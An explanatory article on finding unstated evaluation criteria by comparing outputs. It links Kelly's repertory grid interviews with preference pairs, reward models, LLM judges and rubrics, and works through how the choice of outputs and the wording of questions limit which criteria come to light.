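# Eliciting hidden evaluative criteria by contrasting outputs, and what contrast-based methods miss

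## What it means to find criteria by comparison

Finding criteria by comparison means learning what someone judges by. A judge, human or machine, compares two or more examples and says how they differ or which is better. An interviewer or a program then turns the answers into a written list. Psychologists have used this method since the 1950s, mostly to study how people see one another. AI researchers now use it with the outputs of large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots, because people who can tell a good output from a bad one often cannot explain the difference.

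A criterion is a property of an output that makes a judge rate it higher or lower. A hidden criterion affects the judge's verdicts, but the judge has not stated it. A contrast method is any procedure for finding criteria by comparing outputs with each other.

### Recognising a better answer and explaining it

Shaw and McKnight (1981), in *Personal Decision-Making and Problem-Solving*, describe Jim, a student who wants to buy a car. Jim can list some of his requirements: a cruising speed of 120 mph, 50 miles to the gallon, reliability, and sporty looks. He also has a "feel" about cars that he cannot put into words. This feel will affect his choice, but a written list of his requirements would leave it out.

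People who evaluate AI outputs are often in Jim's position. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine industry practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for LLM outputs. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they discovered those criteria by grading. Even those who graded before writing criteria kept refining their list as they graded more, and they changed earlier grades. The researchers called this criteria drift and concluded that nobody can completely settle the criteria before judging outputs.

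Nine people on one task is weak evidence for so general a conclusion, but a later study, partly by the same team, also supports it. *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) gave each of twelve people with experience of LLM evaluators one of four scoring tasks, including screening résumés and sorting patients by urgency. The participants found their criteria bit by bit as they worked through the model's scores. One asked, "are these criteria ever going to be exhaustive?" Another could see that something needed changing but did not know how to phrase it.

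A developer who reads every output can leave the criteria unstated, but when a program does the judging, somebody has to specify what it should look for. Chopra and colleagues give a case from emergency medicine in which GPT-4.1 gave two injured children the maximum severity score of 4. Clinicians had given a 4 to the first child, who had no pulse and was not breathing, and a 2 to the second, who had a pulse and made eye contact. A clinician who compares the two records can see how the children differ, but cannot tell from the scores whether the model ignored breathing rate or gave too much weight to the blood from the second child's ears.

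### Kelly's constructs and the repertory grid

George Kelly (1905–1967), an American clinical psychologist, published the theory behind contrast methods in 1955. He held that people make sense of the world through distinctions they create themselves, which he called personal constructs. Shaw and Gaines, in *Kelly's "Geometry of Psychological Space" and Its Significance for Cognitive Modeling*, quote his description of a construct as "a basis of making a distinction". In his theory, every construct has two poles. Things at one pole are alike in the respect relevant to the construct, and differ in that respect from things at the other pole.

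On this view a judgement is always a contrast, even when the speaker names only one side. Someone who calls an answer "blunt" has an alternative in mind. The remark is about manners if that alternative is "tactful", but about length if it is "long-winded". Each person chooses their own opposite. Shaw and McKnight list eleven descriptions that someone might give of people who are not friendly, ranging from "hostile" to "quiet".

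Kelly also distinguished contrast from irrelevance. Each construct has a range of convenience, the set of things to which a person finds it useful to apply the construct. The reference publisher EBSCO gives the example of happy and sad, which may be essential for describing one's relatives but don't apply to a tree or a book. A tree falls outside the construct rather than at its sad end.

Psychologists still dispute whether every distinction is between two opposites. For example, identifying a piece of metal as copper rules out gold, silver and iron, none of which is copper's opposite. Even so, EduTech Wiki's *Repertory grid technique* cites the view that researchers may use the interview method without accepting Kelly's picture of the person.

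Kelly's first instrument was the Role Construct Repertory Test, described in a textbook account quoted in Science-Education-Research's *Construct repertory test (The method of triads)*. The client named 20 or 30 acquaintances who fitted a set of roles. These people were the "elements", Kelly's word for the examples being compared. To draw out constructs, the psychologist presented the elements in threes, or triads, and asked how two of them were alike and different from the third. (Later interviewers also use pairs, or dyads.) George Kelly Society's *Repertory Grid Methods* gives a typical reply to the triad of mother, father and self. The speaker says that they and their mother trust people, while their father always suspects people's motives. Trusting versus suspicious is then one of the speaker's constructs. The original test ended when the psychologist had collected enough constructs.

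In the repertory grid, which grew out of the test, the person also places every element on every construct, including the elements that played no part in producing it. Shaw and McKnight work through a grid for Dan, a fictitious teenager who keeps getting into trouble. His elements are a court judge, his father, himself, his ideal self, a policeman and his school principal. Comparing the first three, Dan describes the other two as moaners and says that he does not moan. He then sorts the remaining elements, putting the principal with the moaners and the policeman and his ideal self on the opposite side. Five more triads yield five more constructs, one of them "quiet" versus "big mouth". The interviewer writes down Dan's own words and avoids prompting him.

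Most users now replace the two-way sorting with a rating scale. In the George Kelly Society's illustration, a person who has produced 15 constructs rates 10 elements on each from 1 to 7, which gives a table of 150 numbers. The table shows which constructs go together for that person, for instance whether she also rates everyone she considers trusting as moved by feelings.

### Preference pairs, reward models, LLM judges and rubrics

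AI developers adopted comparison for a different reason. They wanted to train models on human preferences, and the simplest way to record a preference is to offer two responses and ask which is better. The result, called a preference pair, records which response the person chose but not why. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) writes it as (x, y_w, y_l), where x is the prompt, y_w the chosen response and y_l the rejected one.

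In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method of fitting an LLM to people's preferences, developers use a large set of such choices to train a reward model, a program that scores a response with a single number. In one design, described in *SparseRM* (2025), training aligns the scores with the recorded comparisons, so that chosen responses should score higher than rejected ones. The LLM then learns to produce responses that score well. At best, the score combines whatever the people cared about into one number. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, object that this makes it hard to understand why a response did well or badly.

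An LLM judge is a language model that scores or compares outputs according to written instructions. Developers use LLM judges to assess qualities they find hard to test with ordinary code, such as conciseness, an example from Shankar and colleagues. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a proposal for documenting the use of LLM judges, asks users to state their criteria explicitly and define each one, because different definitions of a good summary reflect different ideas of what makes one good.

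A rubric is a written list of criteria for scoring an output, often with a weight for each. Shan and Shao give the usual way of turning it into a score:

r(x, y) = Σ wₖ · s(cₖ, x, y)

Here cₖ is a criterion, s is the score of response y to prompt x on that criterion, and wₖ is the criterion's weight. The judge scores each criterion separately, and the total is the weighted sum of those scores. Early LLM evaluators used criteria that their developers had fixed for a whole task. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a shift toward rubrics that a program generates for each prompt. A person may never have written those criteria down.

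### Where the two traditions meet and where they part

The parts of a repertory grid interview have close counterparts in the evaluation of AI outputs.

| Repertory grid | Evaluation of AI outputs |
|---|---|
| Element | Model output |
| Construct | Criterion |
| Triad or dyad | Preference pair, or a larger set of outputs for one prompt |
| Interviewer | Person or language model that words the criteria |
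| Ratings of all elements on all constructs | Scores of all outputs against a rubric |

The interviewer's counterpart is the elicitor, the person or system that asks for the contrast and words the resulting criterion. In recent work the elicitor is usually a language model. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) uses one to turn preference data into written principles, which AI annotators then test. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) prints the instructions for a similar procedure, which require each principle to begin with "Select the response that" and contain at most 20 words. A second set lists the comparisons that a principle predicts incorrectly and requires a narrower version that corrects those errors. An interviewer who worked this way would break Shaw and McKnight's rule about the person's own words.

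In some procedures, the elicitor does not even have the judge's choices. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) gives a model, acting as a "rubric designer", a prompt and a set of responses, but no record of which response anyone preferred. The model must write pass-or-fail criteria and avoid vague words such as "good". These criteria may well be sensible, but they are still the model's own idea of what matters and may not match a particular person's criteria.

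Kelly also had a different aim, which was to understand how a person sees the world. Many of the distinctions people see involve no preference. The George Kelly Society's illustration includes the construct young versus old, which a person can use to sort her relatives without thinking better of either group. A construct becomes a criterion only when the judge values one pole more than the other, and an interviewer has to ask about that separately.

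*Using the repertory grid and laddering technique* (Crudge and Johnson, 2006) reports a study that resembles present-day evaluation of AI outputs. Ten first-year undergraduates used four search engines (AltaVista, Google, Lycos and Wisenut) to find material for their own coursework. They then compared the engines in pairs, named similarities or differences, gave the opposite of each, and rated every engine on the resulting five-point scales. For a construct such as simple versus cluttered interface, the interviewer asked which pole the student preferred and why. The reasons formed a ladder, for example that a simple interface makes it easier to see where to type, which makes searching quicker. Crudge and Johnson sorted the students' remarks into plain description, evaluative description, and a top layer of key evaluations such as ease and efficiency. Most of the constructs clustered closely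 with the students' overall ratings of the engines' success. Ten students from one department cannot represent search users in general, but the study shows that an interviewer can separate description from preference.

Unlike a grid, which may name a distinction without showing that the person cares about it, a preference pair shows that someone cared about something but doesn't name it. The choices in a preference dataset may also come from many people. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) examines which preferences such datasets contain and finds that a fairly small set accounts for much of the variation between people.

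### A judge of health answers

Suppose that a judge reads a chatbot's answers to health questions and has exactly six criteria.

| Criterion | Opposite pole | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Contains a medical error | Every answer that makes a medical claim |
| Says when to see a doctor | Leaves this out | Questions about symptoms or treatment |
| Plainly worded | Full of technical terms | Every answer |
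| Short | Long | Every answer |
| No invented sources | Cites a source that does not exist | Answers that cite something |
| Reveals no private details | Discloses something personal about someone | Conversations in which the chatbot has such details |

If asked in advance, the judge might say only that answers should be correct and clear. A contrast method should do better. Its coverage is the share of the judge's criteria that its list contains, so if it returned "correct", "plainly worded" and "short", its coverage would be three out of six. With a real judge, nobody has the full table to check against, so it is hard to tell whether the list contains everything the judge cares about. People's confidence in a list is a poor guide to its coverage. The eight experts who tried Attune, the scoring system that Chopra and colleagues built, quickly trusted the criteria it derived from comparisons.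 They trusted the criteria because they could read them, but reading a list doesn't reveal which criteria are missing.

Comparison may never reveal a criterion, even an important one. According to *Exploring the Design Space of Aesthetics with the Repertory Grid Technique* (2020), people will most likely overlook whatever all the elements have in common. If every picture in the set is black, nobody will mention colour. Similarly, if no answer in the sample reveals private details, the judge has no occasion to object to such disclosures, even though a single leaked diagnosis might outweigh everything else on the judge's list.

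The elicitor may also give a criterion the wrong name. Short answers tend to be plainly worded, so if a judge keeps choosing them for their plain language, the elicitor may record the criterion as "short." The mistake shows only when a program uses the list to choose between a long, plain answer and a short one full of jargon, and picks the short one.

Some criteria change as people judge outputs. After seeing an answer that cites a non-existent journal article, a judge may add "no invented sources" to their list. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports additions and refinements of this kind, and raises the question of whether people are discovering what they care about or responding to the peculiarities of the outputs they happened to see. If they are discovering what they care about, the later list is better. Otherwise, another batch of outputs would have produced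 a different list, and neither list would be a reliable guide to the next batch.

Finally, a complete list of criteria can still lack weights. Suppose one answer contains a medical error but meets the other five criteria, while a second is correct but long and technical, so it meets four of the six. With equal weights, the wrong answer wins by five points to four. This judge would never choose it, because correctness matters far more to the judge than style. If the other five criteria each keep a weight of one, the correct answer wins only when correctness has a weight above two, and the list alone doesn't include that information.

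## Choosing which outputs to compare

A judge is unlikely to mention what all the outputs have in common, so whoever picks the outputs limits which criteria are likely to come up.

### Measurable and expressed preferences

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, break the making of a preference dataset into three steps. Someone writes a prompt, one or more language models produce two responses to it, and a judge, usually a person, labels one response as better. The probability of any particular record is the product of three terms:

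Pr(x) · Pr(a, b | x) · Pr(label | a, b, x)

Here x is the prompt, and a and b are the responses. The terms describe which prompts appear, which responses the models give, and which response the judge chooses.

The prompts and responses alone determine the measurable preferences, which are the properties that differ between paired responses. The judge's verdicts are needed only to find the expressed preferences, which are the properties that predict the judge's choices. Movva and colleagues give the example of secular versus traditional values. If the two responses in every pair are either both secular or both traditional, we can't tell from the labels which kind the judges prefer.

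*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes to a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model hardly ever produces the religious reply, the labels will not show that these two groups differ.

A criterion may therefore be missing from a list because the judge doesn't care about it, or because the outputs didn't differ on it. In Community Alignment, a dataset that Zhang and colleagues collected, some answers say the right choice depends on the reader's circumstances, while others recommend one thing outright. Movva and colleagues found this property in 12% of the data. At equal length, an answer that hedged in this way was only about one percentage point more likely to win. The annotators were nearly indifferent on average,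 although opposite tastes may have cancelled out. If the answers had never differed in this respect, the criterion would still have been missing from the list, but there would have been no evidence that the annotators were nearly indifferent to it on average.

Developers can check what a set of paired responses can measure before they pay for any labels. Movva and colleagues do this with a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that finds recurring differences between the responses in each pair. The check uses numerical summaries of the text that are unlikely to capture whether a statement is true, so the researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers. For the health judge in the earlier example, such a check could confirm that the answers vary in length but not that they vary in correctness.

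### How many comparisons a rare flaw needs

Suppose a share p of health answers violates one of the judge's criteria, and violations occur independently. A pair differs on the criterion when exactly one of its two answers violates it, which has probability 2p(1 − p) because it can be either answer. A triad differs when one or two of its answers violate the criterion, which has probability 3p(1 − p)² + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p(1 − p). The probability that none of n random pairs differs is (1 − 2p(1 − p))ⁿ.

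| Share of answers that violate the criterion | Chance that a pair differs | Chance that a triad differs | Chance that 20 pairs all miss it | Pairs needed for a 95% chance of at least one difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 42% | 63% | under 0.01% | 6 |
| 10% | 18% | 27% | 1.9% | 16 |
| 1% | 1.98% | 2.97% | 67% | 150 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 96% | 1,498 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | No number is enough |

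If three answers in ten are full of technical terms, a short session will almost certainly include a pair in which only one answer is. If one answer in a hundred reveals private details, 20 pairs will probably include no disclosures, and even 100 pairs will include none about 13.5% of the time. If no answer in the sample reveals private details, drawing more comparisons from it will not help.

Triads have little advantage over pairs once one counts the answers the judge has to read. For a 95% chance of seeing a difference caused by the 1% flaw, the judge needs 150 pairs or 100 triads, which is 300 answers either way. The chance of catching a rare flaw depends on how many different answers the judge sees, so rearranging the same answers does not help. Twenty answers can form 190 pairs, but there is an 82% chance that none of the 20 reveals private details, in which case none of the pairs can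 expose the criterion.

The table is also optimistic because a judge may overlook a difference between two answers, or talk about something else, and so never name the criterion. If the judge notices and mentions the difference only half the time, finding a 1% flaw takes about twice as many pairs.

Violations also tend to cluster on certain prompts. Suppose that one prompt in 50 leads the model to reveal private details half the time, and no other prompt does. The overall rate is still 1%, but two answers to the same prompt now differ only 1% of the time instead of 1.98%, and the judge needs 299 pairs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one that differs. In general, if q is the rate of violations for a given prompt, the chance that a pair differs falls from 2p(1 − p) by twice the variance of q across prompts. If a model always fails on certain prompts and never on others, no two answers to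 the same prompt will differ in this respect.

### Criteria that always vary together

Even when outputs vary in two properties, a judge's choices can't reveal how much weight each property gets if the two always vary together. Suppose that every short answer in the sample is plainly worded and every long one is technical. Let s be +1 when the first answer in a pair is the shorter one and −1 when the second is, and let t record plain wording in the same way. For a judge who gives weight w₁ to shortness and w₂ to plain wording, the first answer's advantage is w₁s + w₂t. Since s and t are always equal, this is (w₁ + w₂)s. The choices therefore depend only on the sum of the weights, and a judge who cares only about length would make the same choices as one who cares only about wording.

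If every pair sets a long, technical answer against a short, plain one, the judge's choices cannot show whether length or technicality mattered, however many pairs are compared. A few pairs of long, plain answers and short, technical ones would separate the two criteria, but random sampling may not supply them. If one pair in 20 has this form, a random batch of 20 pairs will contain none 36% of the time. The judge can say which property mattered, but without such pairs the elicitor has no choices to check that explanation against.

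Repertory grid users meet the same difficulty when a person rates all the elements identically on two constructs. Yorke (1983), in *The Repertory Grid*, warns against concluding that the constructs mean the same thing. Someone might rate every happy acquaintance as an extrovert and every sad one as an introvert without confusing happiness with sociability. Such a match is more likely to be a coincidence when there are few elements and the scale is coarse. With six elements each sorted into one of two categories, as in Dan's grid, two constructs sorted by coin toss would match on every element one time in 64.

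Yorke also describes an experiment in which the backgrounds of photographs of people influenced the ratings. Similarly, a judge may react to an answer's layout but report that reaction as an opinion about its content.

### Choosing elements for a repertory grid

The Internet Encyclopaedia of Personal Construct Psychology's *Element selection* gives the usual advice on choosing the examples, called elements, for a grid interview. The elements should all be of one kind, none should be a part of another, and together they should cover the topic. The interviewee should know each one from experience. About nine elements are enough for most purposes, and such an interview takes one to two hours.

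The encyclopaedia suggests comparing nine elements in six triads: 1-2-3, 4-5-6, 7-8-9, 1-4-7, 2-5-8 and 3-6-9. These triads include only half of the 36 possible pairs, but any property that varies among the nine elements must differ within at least one triad. If it were constant within every triad, 1, 2 and 3 would match, and the last three triads would match them to the other six elements, so all nine would be the same. The schedule needs few comparisons, but it can only reveal differences that exist among the nine elements. If a flaw occurs in 1% of outputs, there is a 91% chance that none of nine random outputs has it.

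The criteria people name also depend on which outputs they see together. In 2017, repertory grid researchers tested the effect of such combinations in three independent samples. Seventy people compared styles of nutrition, and two groups of 60 compared occupational profiles, which were shown in either dyads or triads. In all three samples, the combination shown had a pronounced effect on the content of the constructs people produced. An elicitor who pairs the same outputs differently can therefore expect a different list of criteria.

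For example, of three health answers, A is short and contains a medical error, B is short and correct, and C is long and correct. A judge who compares B with C will probably talk about length, and one who compares A with B will talk about the error. If the elicitor shows only B and C, correctness never comes up, even though A was available for comparison. Randomising the pairings, or using a schedule like the encyclopaedia's, guards against this.

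Yorke shows what happens when people ignore the advice about elements. In one study, student teachers listed whatever came to mind about teaching, and one list included chalk, the headmaster and worry. Some students found these items hard to compare, and the resulting grids often contained few constructs, many of them very general. Answers to different prompts could be similarly hard to compare. A judge who reads a diet plan beside advice on a rash may have little to say except that the topics differ.

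Yorke also tried a grid in which eleven of the fourteen elements were unfamiliar teachers on video. Despite his experience in teacher development, he found he was distinguishing them by physical appearance and other superficial features. This is one man's experience, but it suggests a risk for AI evaluation. A judge without medical training may not be able to tell which of two health answers is correct, and may compare them by layout or tone instead.

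Yorke argues that most grid users cannot show that their elements are a representative sample, because nobody can define the full population of elements. AI developers are better placed because they can often draw at random from the answers a chatbot has given, although the next version of the chatbot may fail in other ways. But a representative sample contains rare flaws only as often as they occur, so it may still be a poor way to learn what the judge would object to.

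Grid users often include both good and bad examples. The Internet Encyclopaedia of Personal Construct Psychology suggests asking interviewees for a supervisor they liked and one they didn't, and for an effective and an ineffective one. *A Manual for the Repertory Grid* recommends including someone the person knows but dislikes. One example of each may not be enough. Yorke points out that one effective teacher may be authoritarian and another may let pupils lead their own inquiries, and that the choice between them changes which constructs emerge. Similarly, a set of health answers should include more than one kind of good answer.

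Careful preparation does not guarantee that the important criteria will appear. Yorke interviewed 14 science teachers in their first year, using 15 aspects of science teaching that he had piloted. Keeping control of a class was crucial to passing that year, yet only two of the 27 completed grids contained a construct about it. Noise from a class next door seems to have prompted one of the two. When the same teacher repeated the exercise in a quiet room, he did not mention control, although he had just taken a pupil to the deputy head for punishment. The teachers may have thought control was outside the topic, a possibility Yorke left open, or some of them may have had no trouble with it.

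### How narrow model responses are

Zhang and colleagues measured how far model responses fall short of the range of people's preferences. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing, and chose among four responses to each. The researchers had prepared three by hand, two at opposite ends of a value dimension and one balanced between them. The fourth was an ordinary response from Llama-3.3-70B.

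The analysis used two dimensions that the social scientists Inglehart and Welzel found in the World Values Survey. One contrasts traditional and religious beliefs with secular-rational values, which emphasise reason and social change. The other contrasts survival values, meaning economic and physical security, with self-expression and individual autonomy. Participants' average scores centred on the balanced position, but in every country a substantial proportion of people fell clearly on each side of both dimensions.

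The researchers then collected answers to the same prompts from 21 LLMs. In English, nearly all the models' average scores were secular-rational and self-expressive. The researchers took the models' lowest score on each dimension and found that only 41% of people scored at least that high on both. This figure measures how much of the spread of people's values the models reached, not whether the other 59% disliked the models' answers. The main analysis also left out the cases in which people chose the ordinary Llama response. The bias was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models shifted toward traditional and survival values in Hindi.

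Developers usually obtain candidate responses by sampling from a model several times at a high temperature, which makes its word choice more random. This randomness did not reliably make the values in the responses more varied. On average across the models, a set of four such responses included one expressing traditional values 15% of the time and one expressing survival-oriented values 30% of the time.

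Zhang and colleagues then asked a single model to write all four responses at once, with the instruction to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." They call this negatively correlated sampling, because having one kind of response in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. The instruction did not name any value, but the share of sets with a traditional response rose to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented response to 53%. With independent sampling, about one response in five would have to be traditional for 60% of sets of four to include one, compared with about one in 25 for 15% of sets.

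To test whether the extra variety mattered for learning preferences, the researchers made three versions of PRISM, an earlier preference dataset, using the same prompts. The first contained repeated samples from a single model, the second contained PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and the third contained responses from a single model given the diversity instruction. A GPT-4o judge labelled all three versions according to a single value, such as tradition, and the researchers fine-tuned models on the labelled data. Models trained on independent samples, even those from 21 models, had win rates close to chance against the models before fine-tuning. Training on the responses prompted for diversity raised the win rates to about 70–90%.

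The same GPT-4o judge labelled the training data and scored the trained models, so these win rates are not evidence that real people would be more satisfied. They do isolate the effect of the candidate responses, because the prompts and the judge's target value stayed the same. A preference the judge certainly had was almost impossible to learn from one set of pairs but fairly easy to learn from another.

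### PRISM and Community Alignment compared

Zhang and colleagues used the diversity instruction to build Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Movva and colleagues compared Community Alignment with PRISM. Annotators for both datasets received the same instruction to start conversations about values, but the responses they compared varied in different ways.

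In PRISM, responses differed mainly in whether they engaged with the question. When users asked about abortion or religion, some responses gave substantive information and others declined to answer. The responses also varied in style and tone. In Community Alignment, the style was fairly consistent and the content varied. Some responses offered practical steps where others offered advice on mindset, and some recommended luxury options where others suggested cheaper ones. A judge who cared equally about tone and content would seem to care mainly about tone in PRISM and mainly about content in Community Alignment.

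Movva and colleagues think the sampling methods probably caused this difference. PRISM's opening responses came independently from 21 models, while Community Alignment's came from a single model instructed to vary its values. The two datasets also had different annotators and conversations, so this comparison alone cannot establish the cause. Zhang and colleagues' experiment, which varied the responses but kept the prompts fixed, makes the explanation more credible.

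The outputs varied more in values, but not in every other property. An instruction to represent diverse values is unlikely to produce an answer that cites an invented source or leaks a diagnosis. Community Alignment's outputs are also relatively uniform in style, so an elicitor can learn less from them about what people think of tone. An elicitor who wants to learn about a particular kind of property has to check that the outputs differ in it.

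### What each way of choosing reveals

Each way of obtaining outputs makes some criteria easier to find. Each can also produce an artificial contrast, a difference that comes from how the comparison was made and would seldom matter in ordinary use.

| How the outputs are chosen | What it can reveal | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Random samples from one model | Criteria for differences that users often meet | Rare flaws and unusual values never appear |
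| Samples from different models | Criteria about style, tone and willingness to answer | Several properties of one model arrive together |
| Prompts for diversity | Criteria about content the model seldom produces unasked | Responses contain material irrelevant to the question |
| Deliberately flawed outputs | Objections to rare and serious failures | An obvious flaw hides every other difference |
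| Minimal edits | Whether one chosen property affects the verdict | The judge attends to a difference they would normally ignore |

Random samples give the least artificial contrasts, because they differ in the ways that users will see. If one answer in ten has a property, independently of the others, twenty random pairs have a 98% chance of including at least one pair that differs on it. Random pairs are a sensible start, but the judge may never see the failures that matter most.

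Using several models adds variety without anyone having to decide what should vary, but each model's outputs share a set of traits. If one model writes in bullet points and also makes fewer medical errors, a judge who chooses its answers for their accuracy may appear to like bullet points. The elicitor can reduce this problem by including pairs of answers from the same model, in which one trait is more likely to vary without the other.

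Prompted diversity is useful when nobody knows which properties to look for, but the resulting preferences can be misread. Movva and colleagues found that, in Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability and eco-friendly options reduced a response's predicted win rate by 34 percentage points. When they looked at the examples, sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked, so the annotators were apparently objecting to irrelevance. A careless elicitor might have recorded a preference for answers that ignore the environment, which was unlikely given that 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on these choices might still learn to penalise environmental advice when a user asks for it.

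One protection is to keep an ordinary response in the comparison. In the first turn of each Community Alignment conversation, Zhang and colleagues offered three responses written for diversity and one default response from Llama. In a pilot with about 200 people in each country, they also let participants describe a different response if none of the four suited them, and asked them to write their own answers to four further prompts. The researchers acknowledge that they could still have missed important values that appeared in neither the prepared responses nor the participants' writing.

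Deliberately adding flaws to outputs ensures that the judge sees problems that rarely appear in random pairs. Adding a leaked diagnosis to one answer in a pair, for example, guarantees a contrast that 150 random pairs would have only a 95% chance of including. However, someone has to think of the flaw first. Flaws may also be more or less common in the session than in use, so a judge who sees five leaks in 25 comparisons may misjudge how often the chatbot reveals secrets. And if the leak alone decides the choice, the elicitor learns nothing from it about wording or length. It is better to put a flaw into one of two otherwise similar answers, and to study other criteria with other pairs.

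Minimal edits take this idea further by changing one property of an answer and keeping the rest the same. They are the most direct way to separate criteria that usually vary together. To separate length from wording, an elicitor can prepare four versions of an answer with the same medical content: short and plain, short and technical, long and plain, and long and technical. When the judge compares the long, plain version with the short, technical one, the plain version's advantage is w₂ − w₁, so the judge's choice indicates which property has the greater weight.

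It is hard to change only one thing in an output. Shortening a health answer may remove the sentence about when to see a doctor, and the judge would then be objecting to the missing advice, not the length. Edits also draw attention to what changed, so a judge comparing two answers that differ only in a heading may comment on the heading even if they would otherwise never have noticed it. Because the editor must choose what to change, edits are better for testing a suspected criterion than for discovering one nobody has thought of.

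An elicitor with time for 40 comparisons might therefore use 20 random pairs, 10 with prompted diversity, 5 with planted flaws and 5 with minimal edits, and record each pair's type. If the judge objects to a property only in the pairs with prompted diversity, the elicitor can look for prompts where it matters and ask the judge again before adding it to the list of criteria.

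## Wording the comparison

Even with well-chosen outputs, the criteria that come up depend on what the elicitor asks. Repertory grid interviewers have tried many wordings since the 1950s, though most versions of the interview follow the same order.

### The interview step by step

Isaksson Persson and Hartell (2021), in *Is it Possible to Reveal Tacit Knowledge with ACJ and RGT?*, describe the usual version, which begins with a set of three elements, called a triad. The characteristic that two of the elements share becomes the emergent pole, the end of the construct that the interviewee names first. A description of the third element becomes the other end, the implicit pole. The interviewee then rates every element from 1 to 5, where 1 means the element fits the emergent pole, 5 means it fits the implicit pole, and 3 means it fits both equally. The interviewer then repeats the process with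 another triad.

In *Change in self-construal*, a study of women admitted to a mother and baby unit, the interviewers also asked each woman which end of every construct she preferred, and for examples of behaviour at both ends to check that they had understood her. In a comparison of health answers, an example of "clear" might be a dose given in teaspoons, which would help a rubric writer more than the word alone.

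With a pair of elements, the interviewer can first ask whether they are more alike or more different. *A Manual for the Repertory Grid* describes a client, Daniel, who said he and his mother were alike because both were anxious. The interviewer then asked for the opposite of anxious, and he said "relaxed". When Daniel compared his parents, he called his father irresponsible and his mother committed, which gave both ends of a construct at once.

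Asking a judge how two outputs are alike can bring up criteria on which they don't differ. Yorke points out that a person who calls two things alike presumably has in mind something else that lacks the shared quality. A judge who reads two health answers may remark that neither says when to see a doctor, because they remember other answers that did. Asking how the two answers differ is unlikely to prompt that remark.

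A rating in the middle of the scale can be misleading. An answer that cites nothing is not halfway between one that cites real journals and one that cites invented ones, but a judge who has to give a number will probably choose 3. Two answers rated 3 may then have less in common than two at opposite ends of the scale. Letting the judge mark a construct as not applicable is safer.

Interviewers also differ on when to stop. *Construing motherhood across generations in Taiwan's social transition* collected ten constructs from each mother. *Content Analysis of the Construction of Self and Others* studied women with bulimia and a comparison group of students. Its interviewers presented pairs until no new constructs came up, and both groups averaged about 32. A limit of ten would have removed two-thirds of them. But people who stop producing constructs may just be tired, and the manual warns that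 answers can become superficial towards the end.

Some interviewers forbid repetition. *Mothers’ Perceptions of Toddler Beverages*, for example, let each mother use a construct only once. This saves time, but it may lead people to reword an old idea and present it as new. *Exploring the Design Space of Aesthetics with the Repertory Grid Technique* kept earlier constructs out of sight for this reason. Repetition is also useful evidence, since a judge who mentions medical errors in eight comparisons out of ten probably cares about them.

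### A grid of five health answers

Suppose a judge reads five answers, A to E, to the same question about a persistent cough. Comparing A, B and C, the judge says that A and B get to the point and C rambles. Comparing A, D and E, the judge finds A and E easy to follow and D hard to follow. Comparing B, C and D, the judge says that B and C explain when to see a doctor and D does not. After each comparison, the judge rates all five answers.

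| Rated 1 | A | B | C | D | E | Rated 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets to the point | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 | Rambling |
| Easy to follow | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 | Hard going |
| Says when to see a doctor | 5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | Leaves this out |

The top two rows are almost the same. A simple measure of how closely two rows match is

match = 1 − Σ|aᵢ − bᵢ| / 4n

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the ratings of answer i on the two constructs, n is the number of answers, and 4 is the largest possible difference on a five-point scale. The top two rows differ by one point out of a possible 20, so they match at 95%. The doctor row matches them at only 50% and 45%. Reversing that row, in case the judge named its poles in the other order, raises the figures to 60% and 55%.

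The judge may therefore have a single criterion, something like ease of reading, and have named it twice. If a rubric included both names and weighted every item equally, ease of reading would count twice as much as advice about seeing a doctor.

Two rows filled in at random would match this closely only about once in 350 tries, but two separate criteria may still have varied together in this set. The elicitor can test this by adding a sixth answer that is long but plainly written. If the judge rates it 5 for rambling and 1 for ease, the match falls to 79%, and both criteria should stay. If the judge finds it hard to read because of its length and rates it 5 on both, the match is 96%, and the elicitor has a good reason to suggest merging them.

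Comparing columns is also useful. Answers A and E differ by only one point across the first three constructs, so if the judge strongly prefers E, the grid is probably missing a criterion. The elicitor can show A and E together and ask how they differ. The judge may then point out that A recommends a dangerous dose of cough medicine, which is a matter of medical accuracy that none of the three constructs covers.

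WebGrid, a program that conducts repertory grid interviews online, makes both checks automatically. In one example from *WebGrid Elicitation*, a user rates six vehicles on four constructs. The program reports that "utilitarian–sporty" and "common–exotic" are very similar and offers to add another vehicle to distinguish them. It also finds the Acura Integra very similar to the Toyota T100 and offers to add another construct. The user had left out a rather obvious distinction, since the Integra is a small car and the T100 is a pickup truck.

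### Triads or pairs

Kelly used triads because three is the smallest number of elements that can show both a likeness and a contrast. Caputi and Reddy (1999), in *A comparison of triadic and dyadic methods of personal construct elicitation*, had 24 people complete one grid with triads and another with pairs, and varied which came first. Each grid had 8 elements and 12 constructs. Triads produced a greater variety of construct types, and the two methods differed on some measures of how the constructs were organised. Because the number of constructs was fixed, the experiment could not show which method would produce more if people were free to continue.

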